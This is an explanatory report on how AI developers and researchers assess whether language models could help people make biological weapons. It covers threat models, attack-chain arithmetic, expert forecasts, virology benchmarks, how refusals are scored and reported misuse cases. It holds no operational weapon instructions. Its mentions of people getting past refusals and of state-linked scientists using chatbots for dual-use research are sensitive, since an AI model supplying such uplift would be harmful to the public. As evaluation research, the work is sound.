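A threat model for a biological weapon starts with an actor and an aim. The actor might be a student working alone, a terrorist group with money and a workshop, or a state laboratory, and the aim might be anything from a single murder to an epidemic. The assessor then lists the steps the actor would take to cause that harm and marks those where an AI model could help. Testing whether a model can teach basic laboratory skills makes sense for a novice but is nearly pointless for a virologist, who already has them.

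In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or inconsistent. Zhang proposes that developers specify six attributes of the attacker before testing begins: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Time is easy to overlook, but a model that saves a month of work could matter a great deal to someone who expects the police to intervene, even though it matters little to a ten-year state programme.

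Biosecurity researchers call these steps a chain. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) uses a version from earlier work, in which someone forms an intention, settles on a biological idea, turns the idea into data and the data into a living agent, and releases it. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) identifies three barriers that AI could lower for a person working alone or in a very small group: finding an agent that could cause an epidemic, learning the laboratory skills to make it, and planning an attack without being stopped.

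### A chain of six steps

Suppose an attack takes six steps, the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each one, and failure at any step ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, the overall chance of success is 0.5 to the sixth power, or about 1.6%. The table shows how that chance changes under other assumptions. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Assumption | Chance of completing all six steps |
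|---|---|
| 50% at every step, one attempt each | 1.6% |
| A model raises one step to 90% | 2.8% |
| A model raises every step to 70% | 11.8% |
| 50% at every step, two independent attempts each | 17.8% |
| 70% at every step, two independent attempts each | 56.8% |
| Half of attackers have 90% at every step, half have 10% | 26.6% |

In this example, modest help at every step raises the overall chance of success more than excellent help at one. Making one step certain would only double the overall chance, while raising every step from 50% to 70% would multiply it by about 7.5. But this depends on the steps being equally hard initially. If one step started at 1%, a model that raised it to 50% would make the whole attack fifty times more likely. An assessor therefore needs to know which step is hardest before deciding which abilities to test.

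Retries change the calculation. An attacker who can try each step twice completes the chain 17.8% of the time without AI, which is better than an attacker who has a model's help at every step but only one attempt. When both attackers get two attempts per step, the model's help multiplies the chance of success by about 3 instead of 7.5, but the absolute increase is much larger. A second attempt is useless to someone who repeats the same mistake, so troubleshooting advice is valuable partly because it changes what the attacker does the second time. Some steps allow no second attempt, for instance when a failure would alert the police.

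Success at different steps may also be correlated, because someone who is good at one step is probably good at others. In the last row of the table, the average chance of success at each step is still 50%, but half the population has a 90% chance at each step and the other half has a 10% chance. The stronger half completes the chain 53% of the time, and the weaker half almost never does. If a model lifts the weaker half from 10% to 50% at every step, the whole population's chance of completing the chain rises by less than one percentage point. If it lifts the stronger half from 90% to 95%, that chance rises by about ten points. In this example, a small improvement in experts matters more than a large one in novices, although the world has far more novices than this even split assumes.

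### Who could supply the numbers

A bench scientist could estimate how often a beginner fails at a laboratory step, whether the beginner would notice the failure, and whether skill at one task carries over to the next. Someone who has only read about the work would be guessing. A weapons specialist can better estimate how often past groups obtained what they needed, kept their plans secret or gave up, and some of the evidence is classified.

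Righetti gives an example of a model with the numbers filled in, using six quantities instead of six steps. He drew on case studies of bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with biology and biosecurity experts. The table gives his estimates for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else, in that order. The last column is a judgement about which experts could best supply each number, and isn't from his report.

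| Quantity | Without AI help | With an AI that coaches laboratory work and planning | Who could best supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in each group | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Unchanged | Statisticians |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% | Bench scientists who have trained beginners |
| Share who would still be caught or stopped | 67%; 33%; 33% | Unchanged | Weapons specialists, police |
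| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 | Weapons specialists, terrorism researchers |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | Unchanged | Virologists, epidemiologists |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | Unchanged | Epidemiologists |

On these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Righetti thinks this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and made their own estimates, in which the median chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

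The agreement is weaker evidence because the reviewers had his analysis in front of them. His 90% range for the risk with AI help runs from 0.15% to 13%, a more than eightyfold difference. A company can't use numbers this uncertain to decide whether to release a model. They are more useful for identifying which assumption two experts disagree about, which is hard when each only calls the risk "low" or "serious".

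Righetti also defines testable thresholds. The laboratory threshold is met if a randomised trial shows that AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus. The planning threshold is met if a panel of experts judges an AI-assisted attack plan satisfactory. Running the trial would require scientists, and the panel would require people who understand attackers.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

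The share of people who could make a virus depends heavily on how much tacit knowledge an attacker needs, and experts disagree about this. Peppin and colleagues stress that using biological information takes specialist training and a well-equipped laboratory. They cite estimates, including one by Righetti, that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. In his 2025 report, Righetti puts the number who could engineer viruses at 89,000, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000.

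Many biologists find it obvious that a lack of laboratory skill holds attackers back, because they remember having to acquire that skill. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a journalist with a doctorate in neuroscience points out that reading every biology textbook wouldn't teach a computer science graduate to measure a tiny volume of liquid without contaminating it, or to work out why a reaction had failed.

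The opposing case rests partly on a surprising result from 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written troubleshooting test meant to probe hands-on knowledge. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, which introduced the test, told Transformer that people may call this knowledge tacit because they can't hold so many scattered facts in their heads without years of experience to connect them. A language model can hold that many facts. If he is right, much of what looks like practical skill is a large collection of small facts that nobody had put together.

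Both sides could be right, since laboratory skill includes both physical technique and diagnosing problems, and models seem to have learned a good deal about diagnosis. But a model can only diagnose what the user describes, and a beginner may leave out an important detail without realizing it is important. This fits Transformer's report that in red-teaming exercises at Google and Anthropic, models generally helped experts work faster but confused novices through flattery, missing detail and poor strategic judgement. In a laboratory trial of 153 novices, those given mid-2025 models did no better than those with only the internet.

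Before the results of that trial came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median virologist predicted that 30% of novices would complete the three core tasks with the internet alone and 40% with a model. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%, which was closer but still too high for the group with a model.

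The virologists may have been thinking of students with a supervisor nearby, whereas participants in the trial got minimal instructions. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. Still, the result suggests that bench scientists who know why an experiment fails may not be able to predict how often beginners will fail at it. A company would do better to ask virologists which steps are hard and then measure how beginners do.

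Biological attacks are extremely rare, even though the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use them. But if few people are both skilled and malicious, AI that gives the skills to many more people could increase the number who are both. Batalis also notes that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen attacks in all of history, which makes it hard to say whether a lack of knowledge is what has been stopping people.

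### Whether the assessments had a sound threat model

Peppin and colleagues argued in 2024 that researchers were measuring AI's effect on biological risk before they had described the risk properly. They examined two threat models. In one, a chatbot gives an attacker information and planning help. In the other, specialised AI tools that work with proteins or genomes help someone design a more dangerous biological agent. They found that published work on both dealt with an early part of the process leading to an attack and offered little evidence about the rest. They knew of no empirical study that connected better access to information with any later step.

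The chatbot studies also had problems. One did not compare chatbots with ordinary internet access, and the three that did found no clear increase in risk. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that later helped build one of OpenAI's tests, was involved in all three. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. They recommended analysing the whole chain of steps that leads to harm, paying more attention to AI built for biology, and running better-controlled experiments. Several of them work for Cohere or Mistral, which make AI models and might benefit from lighter scrutiny, but others are at universities, and the argument is sound regardless of their affiliations.

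Some of what Peppin and colleagues asked for now exists. Righetti's report analyzes the whole chain, at least for one kind of attacker, and the 153-person trial tested physical work instead of written plans. OpenAI has written detailed scenarios but keeps them private. Peppin and colleagues' verdict on AI models is out of date, because it concerned GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and OpenAI now treats its leading models as High for biology.

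Treating chatbots and biological tools as separate threat models also makes less sense than it did. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that combining the two may create abilities that testing either one alone would miss. An AI agent could run a specialised tool for someone who doesn't know how to use it. Assessors of that risk would need to understand both the software and the biology.

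The link between test results and real harm is still mostly a matter of judgement. Anthropic admitted this in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. In a passage that Transformer quotes, the company wrote that "we have a limited understanding of the threat actors". More virologists wouldn't fill that gap, which Anthropic attributed partly to restrictions on access to information.

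#### Starting from dual-use research

Biologists have long had to judge which of their own experiments could produce something dangerous. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (2024), a commentary in *Nature*, argues that AI assessments should build on that experience with dual-use research. An assessor who does this first asks which results would be dangerous, then whether a model makes them achievable. The alternative is to start with questions that are easy to ask a chatbot and then try to work out what a high score means.

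The commentary describes tests that Los Alamos National Laboratory began with OpenAI in July 2024. People asked GPT-4o for help with standard laboratory tasks, such as keeping cells alive and separating the components of a sample. The tasks are harmless in themselves, and a scientist can see whether the advice works.

This approach involves bench scientists at the beginning, when they are most useful. But experience of dual-use research comes mainly from legitimate scientists in institutions with safety committees. It can show that an experiment is dangerous without showing who would want to do it, whether they could pay for it, or what they would do next.

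### The lone attacker with a pandemic virus

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an article for TIME, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that assessments fixate on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and organised groups. Rebecca Hersman is a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson works on biosecurity at a British think tank. They also argue that a pandemic virus is a poor substitute for other weapons. Making a chemical weapon, an explosive or a biological agent that doesn't spread involves different technical steps, so each needs its own tests.

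Hersman and Nelson place only part of the blame on the companies. Companies lack classified intelligence about what states and terrorist groups are doing, and governments lack the companies' knowledge of their own models and users. The two propose partnerships in which people with security clearance can see both kinds of information. This would bring weapons specialists into threat modeling, the stage where the public record mentions them least.

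The objection applies more to what companies test than to what they say they consider. OpenAI's threat models cover groups and states, though its tests for GPT-6 Astra are all about biology. Anthropic has also considered states. Zhang notes that the company could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Righetti writes only about lone attackers but says that state programmes and agents such as anthrax need separate analysis.

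There are decent reasons to include a lone attacker with a virus in threat models. A contagious agent could kill far more people than the attacker could reach in person. States already have scientists and may have their own AI models, so a public chatbot probably helps them less than it helps a lone attacker. The think tank CNAS (2024) judged that states were unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term, because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, but that lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups had an "unnerving track record" of trying. These reasons don't justify using a virus test to judge whether a model can help with nerve agents.

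### What users have done with AI models

Companies can now compare their threat models with some real users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its cases concern biology. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes them as two grant applications, one to make chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity and one on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, planning for bird flu experiments, and two projects on toxins.

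The users were working scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, so none of them looks like the lone novice. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* reports that Anthropic suspected the users in each case of having ties to a government or military in a country where it doesn't allow its services, or of deliberately hiding their identities and locations. The chikungunya application described the researchers as civilians but was linked to a military research institute.

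Claude's help also differed from what most tests measure. In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with weaker versions of Claude over several weeks, mostly about study design, data analysis and writing. Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited. In the smallpox-family case, a customer used Claude Opus 5 to prepare a whole grant application, including the hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. Testing whether a model can rescue a beginner's failed experiment wouldn't detect this kind of help to people who already know what they are doing.

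These cases support Hersman and Nelson's point that assessors should study states, but they are weak evidence about how dangerous states are. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and all of this work could have had a legitimate use. The company also chose its most notable cases, and its rules affect who appears in them. It banned one of the toxin researchers for evading its regional restrictions, which an attacker in a permitted country wouldn't need to do.

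Anthropic counted roughly 35 research projects in a 30-day review of users connected with institutions in hostile countries. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* calls the activity potentially concerning, while Business Standard says most of it was civilian science, some with dual-use potential. A biologist could explain what each project might produce, but deciding whether to worry about it required knowledge of the institution behind it. The institution was one of Anthropic's reasons for suspicion in the chikungunya case.

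#### Boko Haram

The other evidence comes from 57 face-to-face interviews that Antonia Juelich conducted with 27 former members of Boko Haram, an organised terrorist group in north-east Nigeria. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published the study in July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members said both of the group's main factions used AI for help with weapons, tactical planning, security and reviews after missions. They named chatbots from most of the large AI companies.

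The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that Juelich found Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional", though some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. Neither Boko Haram nor its rival offshoot ISWAP has acquired chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to ADF Magazine. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, Juelich says the public emphasis on such weapons overlooks what extremist groups are already doing with AI.

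The study's 27 interviewees had left the organisation they described, and they may misremember or exaggerate. They also came from one conflict, so they can't represent terrorists in general. But they said the organisation uses AI to solve practical problems, and such problems have spoiled chemical attacks before. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that the cult could have killed many more if it had planned the release better. Götting, too, said that the operational side of an attack is less well understood than the laboratory work, which is what most assessments test.

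Neither source contains much about lone attackers, who Hersman and Nelson think get too much attention. If Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year is roughly right, a lone attacker would probably not have caused an epidemic by now, however seriously companies should take the possibility.

### What the experts forecast

Because there have been so few attacks to count, researchers have asked experts to estimate probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's study, which it summarizes in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, was the largest of its kind when it appeared in 2025. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI models had reached particular levels of ability by early 2026.

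The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and some of the other abilities raised it by a similar amount. The superforecasters gave similar answers. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert's estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against manipulation and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove most of the added risk.

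The experts were better qualified in biology than in the study of attackers. Of the 46, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology, 11 in biosecurity only and 8 in wet-lab biology only. They included leading molecular biologists, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium and think-tank researchers. The institute doesn't mention anyone from intelligence or a weapons programme, though some may have taken part. The forecast depends on both what is possible in a laboratory and how many people would attempt an attack.

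The respondents did badly at predicting when AI would reach these abilities. Most thought a model wouldn't match the top virology team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already matched it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thinks models had probably also reached another listed ability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

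The 1.5% figure may overstate the current risk, even though the condition has been met. The experts gave that number for a scenario in which a model matched the top team by early 2026, years before most of them expected it. They might have attached less importance to the test if they had known how soon a model would pass it. A later survey suggests that they would have. When Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028, the median answer was again 0.3%, even though the survey's definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different participants, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a company shouldn't rely on a conditional forecast to judge how dangerous a model has become once the condition is met.

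Parry and colleagues surveyed the forecasters again after the laboratory trial, and 65 responded. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. If a future trial found that a model made novices five times as likely to succeed, the forecasters would roughly double their estimate. They evidently thought that laboratory skill mattered but that other barriers would remain.

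The individual estimates behind these medians varied widely. In the first round, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%. Forecasts can also differ by type of expert. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports an earlier set of forecasts in which biological risk experts gave a median chance of 10.25% that a genetically engineered pandemic would kill more than 1% of the world's population within a five-year period by 2100. About nine in ten superforecasters gave a lower number.

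A company that consults only biosecurity specialists could therefore get a much more alarming answer than one that also asks good general forecasters. Nobody can yet say which group is right about pandemics. Forecasts about the laboratory trial could be checked against its result, and the 15 most accurate respondents were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists among them.

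## Written tests of biological knowledge

Most of the automated biology tests that AI companies run are written exams called benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers that can be given to different models. Scientists write and check the questions and set the human baseline before a company tests a model, so the meaning of a score depends on how they did that work.

### How virologists made the Virology Capabilities Test

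The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio has 322 questions about practical work in virology laboratories, such as growing cells, isolating a virus and finding out why an experiment failed. Many questions include a picture, because virologists often diagnose problems by eye. SecureBio left out general molecular biology, which is not specific to virology, and overtly hazardous material. The VCT therefore measures knowledge close to what an attacker would need, but not the most dangerous parts of it.

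Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, examined the test in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of companies' biological evaluations. They explain that the test's writers wanted questions that would matter in practice and that nobody could answer by searching the internet. Those aims are hard to combine, since useful laboratory advice tends to end up in a manual or a forum. The questions that meet both aims draw on knowledge that colleagues share in the lab.

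Virology experts also reviewed the questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), whose developers ran part of the test on their own model. Review is necessary because laboratory practices differ, and a technique that one virologist relies on might make no difference for another. Errors can remain after review, and biologists have alleged errors in another benchmark, BioMysteryBench. The Beam developers count 279 questions in the VCT, of which 172 need images, so they used only the 107 text-only questions. The smaller total of 279 may come from a revision, as SecureBio has also produced an updated version, VCT-v2.

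For each question, the candidate gets a list of statements and earns the mark only by choosing every correct one and no others. If the list has five statements, someone who guesses at random will get the whole question right about 3% of the time. A virologist who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time will get about 22% of the questions right (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22).

This is close to the experts' actual score. About three dozen virologists averaged 22.1% on the test, answering questions from their own subfields with access to the internet. Their average was low partly because of how the test was marked.

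### What "beats experts" means

Models have since scored well above that figure. SecureBio scored GPT-5.5 at 52.0% in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol at about 54% in its next report. GPT-6.2 Astra reached about 61% in the autumn, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Opus 5.5 is also near the top of SecureBio's chart. GPT-6.2 Astra did about equally well on VCT-v2, which SecureBio designed to be more resistant to shortcuts such as guessing from the wording, so shortcuts probably explain little of the result.

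If every question had five statements, a score of 61% would correspond to judging about 91% of the statements correctly, compared with 74% for the virologists. The model is still clearly better, but "nearly three times the expert score" exaggerates the difference.

GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the VCT, and SecureBio had seen only one other model do that, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best expert's score is harder to beat than the average, but it is also less reliable. SecureBio often gives each expert only some of the questions, so luck can raise the top score. If 36 equally good virologists each answered ten questions, with a 22% chance of getting each one right, the highest score would usually be 50% or more. On World Class Biology, another SecureBio test, one expert outscored GPT-5.5 but had answered only two questions.

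The exam conditions also favour the model. The experts who took the VCT had internet access but no laboratory, whereas in practice a virologist can repeat the experiment, re-examine the sample or ask someone who has had the same problem. OpenAI bases most of its pass marks on scientists' scores, so those pass marks depend on the exam conditions as well as on who took part.

For its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta compared a new coding model's scores on biology tests with those of three open models that anyone can already download, rather than with people's scores. The new model scored at or below the level of the other models, and Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk. This comparison is quick and needs no virologists, but it shows only that the new model is no worse than models that are already available. If those are dangerous, the new one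 may be too.

Small differences between models' scores warrant some caution. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points, but that margin appears to reflect only how much the model's answers vary when it repeats the same questions. In its report, Meta treats the limited number of questions as a separate source of uncertainty. If SecureBio's virologists had written a different 322 questions of the same kind, GPT-5.5 could easily have scored three points higher or lower, and three points is the entire gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison between those two models is somewhat firmer than either score alone because they answered the same questions.

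### Other tests, public and private

Biologists have written many other exams for AI models, and some of these exams relate much more closely than others to making a weapon.

| Test | Form | What the questions cover |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) | Multiple choice; 1,273 questions in biology and 408 in chemistry | Hazardous knowledge of a textbook kind |
| LAB-Bench | Multiple choice, in several subsets | Skills of a research assistant, such as finding an error in a procedure |
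| Virology Capabilities Test | Choose every correct statement; 322 questions | Troubleshooting in virology |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Modelled on the VCT | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Modelled on the VCT | Work with pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse |
| World Class Biology | Free answers marked against a list of criteria; 96 questions | Knowledge that only a handful of specialists have |
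| Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark | Free answers that experts grade; 1,010 prompts | Biological and operational parts of an attack with bacteria |

Ho and Berg think the VCT is much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench. They thought WMDP's questions often resembled a science quiz, perhaps because its makers mainly wanted to help developers remove dangerous knowledge from models. However, WMDP is the only test in the table with a chemistry section. In one part of LAB-Bench, the model has to find mistakes that the writers inserted into published procedures. An attacker could look up the correct procedures, so it is unclear what a good score proves. OpenAI's test based on scientists' own unpublished procedures is better in this respect, since an attacker could not look them up.

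Ho and Berg thanked Jasper Götting of SecureBio for comments on their review, so their praise for SecureBio's test isn't completely independent, but the reasons they give are sound.

SecureBio's two newer tests extend the VCT. The molecular biology test covers more ordinary skills, which a virologist would take for granted but a novice might lack. The human pathogens test covers more sensitive knowledge, and a panel of experts chose the pathogens. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on the first and 64.7% on the second, again above all the experts. The score on the more sensitive test may be higher because its questions are easier.

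Companies also write tests that they don't publish. OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that people with master's degrees and doctorates in biology had helped it create and validate evaluation data, and that specialists in bioweapons and bioterrorism had helped shape its capability assessments. Meta runs two private tests of its own for high-risk biology, one on knowledge and one on laboratory procedures, alongside SecureBio's.

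Keeping test questions private helps keep them and their answers out of later models' training data. But outsiders can't check a private question, and an ambiguous or mistaken one can go unnoticed for years. A partial solution is to publish a sample and give some of the rest to a trusted outsider. According to *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, OpenAI released 10 of the 129 problems in GeneBench-Pro, its test of computational biology, and gave another 50 to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. SecureBio keeps some question sets private and adds marker text to its tests that would reveal if they had leaked into training data.

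Most of OpenAI's Critical-level tests avoid leaks by using unpublished results, and the company added another test of this kind for GPT-6.2. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics and had the model estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. The scientists don't need to know the answer when they design the experiment, because the experiment provides it. This makes the method attractive for testing abilities beyond those of existing experts, where no virologist could write a reliable marking scheme. Twenty-one results are too few to support firm conclusions, and OpenAI calls the test exploratory.

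### Epoch AI's review of eight companies

In June 2025, shortly after Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Ho and Berg asked whether companies' tests gave good evidence about bioweapons risk. They went through the reports that eight companies published with their models and noted each release whose report gave at least a line or two on the method and results of a biological evaluation. They then compared the tests with the arguments of people who doubt that chatbots make bioweapons easier to build.

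Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind and Meta reported less. Ho and Berg found nothing published by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether they had tested for biological risk. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

The companies described the remaining evaluations so briefly that it was hard to judge their quality. In one of Anthropic's trials, for example, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the company would have seen significant additional risk if a model had raised that score fivefold, to 125%. Anthropic hadn't explained whether the scale went above 100%. Some secrecy about biological tests is reasonable, but disclosing the range of a scoring scale wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Researchers have since drafted a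 reporting standard, STREAM, to address this kind of omission.

Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to make a bioweapon. But they thought Anthropic was largely right to add its safeguards, because the evidence didn't rule out the danger. OpenAI also adds safeguards as a precaution.

In their review, Ho and Berg named the VCT as the one common public benchmark that models had not largely mastered. No model had then outscored all of its experts, but current models do so by a wide margin. xAI, which had published nothing at the time, has since run the VCT and reported on it. Ho and Berg also complained that outsiders could rarely compare different companies' models on a demanding test. SecureBio now publishes scores for many developers' models on the same benchmarks, sometimes from tests run before the models' release. Researchers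 have also run the kind of physical laboratory trial that Ho and Berg thought was needed to address the sceptics' objections.

### Why a low score is more useful than a high one

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum, or so far above the experts, that higher scores no longer distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. Ho and Berg found that most public biology benchmarks became saturated within about two years.

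Even before models saturate a test, a low score is stronger evidence of low risk than a high score is of high risk. A model that can't explain why a cell culture died is unlikely to coach a novice through the much longer job of making a virus, which requires that kind of knowledge. But the novice also needs materials, equipment, manual skill and time, so a model can have all the knowledge in the test and still make little difference to what people manage to do.

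Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assessor starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a new model could seriously help a novice. Suppose also that 95% of models that could do so would get a high score on a certain test, as would 60% of models that couldn't. A low score would then cut the assessor's estimate to about 3%, while a high score would raise it only to about 28%. If models improved until 95% of those that couldn't seriously help a novice also got a high score, the estimate would stay at 20% whatever the result, and the test would be useless for this decision.

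A test stays useful only if its writers can find questions that harmless models fail. This gets harder as models improve, and it requires scientists with increasingly rare expertise. World Class Biology is an attempt at such a test, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it in the summer of 2026. The same model passed only 28.7% of the problems in GeneBench-Pro, which shows that difficult biology tests still exist. But GeneBench-Pro covers genomic data analysis, so a low score on it is only mildly reassuring about risks involving viruses.

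### How to score a refusal

A low score is also much weaker evidence that a model lacks knowledge if the model refused to answer some questions. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly, and refuses the other 10. There are three common ways to score it.

| Treatment of the 10 refusals | Calculation | Score | Assumption about what the model knows |
|---|---|---|---|
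| Count them as wrong | 60 out of 100 | 60% | None of the 10 answers |
| Leave them out | 60 out of 90 | 67% | The same share of the 10 as of the rest |
| Count them as right | 70 out of 100 | 70% | All 10 answers |

The first rule fairly measures how much the model helps an ordinary user, who gets nothing from a refusal, but it is a bad measure of capability because someone who gets around the refusals may get correct answers from the model. The third rule gives an upper limit, which suits a company that wants to be cautious. SecureBio's "refusal-corrected" scores follow the second rule.

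The second rule works well when refusals are few or random. But models refuse the questions that look most dangerous, which may be harder or easier than the others. Under this rule, Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test despite refusing more than 90% of the questions. Its answers to the rest don't show how it would have scored on the whole test, and SecureBio flags such results on its charts.

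Refusals can also be hard to identify, since GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a request and then supplied part of the answer. In a SecureBio test of whether models can use specialised biological software, GPT-5.5 declined one task in every run but still earned marks on it. If SecureBio had excluded refusals, it would have had no results for that task.

Models' refusals can also change over time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes running the same 542 prompts on the same models repeatedly. Experts with doctorates wrote the prompts for this test, BioTIER, and sorted them by how dangerous an answer would be. Most models behaved consistently in October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. A score from launch day may therefore be out of date a month later, even though the model has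 the same name.

### GPT-Rosalind-6

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that only approved organisations can use. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers eight biological tests. One is a test of knowledge about biological threats that OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific. Whether the model scored above or below the threshold on this test depended on how refusals were counted.

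Infobae reported the figures from the card. The model attempted each question 32 times, and OpenAI marked its most frequent answer. The model scored 78.3% when refusals counted as wrong, just under the 80% that OpenAI treats as indicating High capability. To estimate how much ability safety training might be masking, OpenAI also calculated a score that counted refusals as correct, which was 85.0%. With this adjustment, the model passed the High mark on three of the four tests for that level, and OpenAI kept it in the High category.

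The model refused 9.4% of the time, but the adjustment added only 6.7 points. The most likely reason is that the refusal rate covers all attempts, whereas the score depends on the most common response to each question, so an occasional refusal doesn't affect it.

A hypothetical test of 1,000 questions would give exactly these numbers if the model refused 67 questions on all 32 attempts and another 108 on 8 of the 32. Refusals would then make up 9.4% of all responses. But the most common response to each of the 108 questions would still be an answer, so counting refusals as correct would change only the 67 from wrong to right and raise the score by 6.7 points. Another possible explanation is that the model sometimes refuses and gives the correct answer in the same response. That response may already be marked correct, so counting the refusal as correct would add nothing. OpenAI's method could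 involve both effects.

GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model can do. OpenAI did no further training for GPT-Rosalind-6, but changed what the model will answer and who can use it. Astra scored 63.3% on the same test, 15 points lower than GPT-Rosalind-6, because it refused 29.2% of the questions. Without the refusals, the scores are very roughly 89% for Astra and 86% for GPT-Rosalind-6. The gap in the unadjusted scores therefore reflects how many questions each model refused, rather than a difference in knowledge.

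### Mistakes that testers caught

On the same day, OpenAI corrected the system card for GPT-6 Astra. The card had listed a score of 61.6% on World Class Biology, a test that SecureBio ran. Infobae reports that Astra could search the web during the test, while the comparison models could not. Without web search, Astra scored 59.2%.

The 2.4-point difference amounts to about two of the test's 96 questions, and it didn't change the classification. The error was in the software settings, so no virologist reading the questions and answers would have noticed it. Finding it takes someone who can compare the settings of every run. The original mistake was in an outside assessor's result, and it isn't publicly clear whether SecureBio, OpenAI or somebody else spotted it. Outside testing helps with this kind of error mainly because a second organisation has a reason to recheck the figures before putting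 its name to them.

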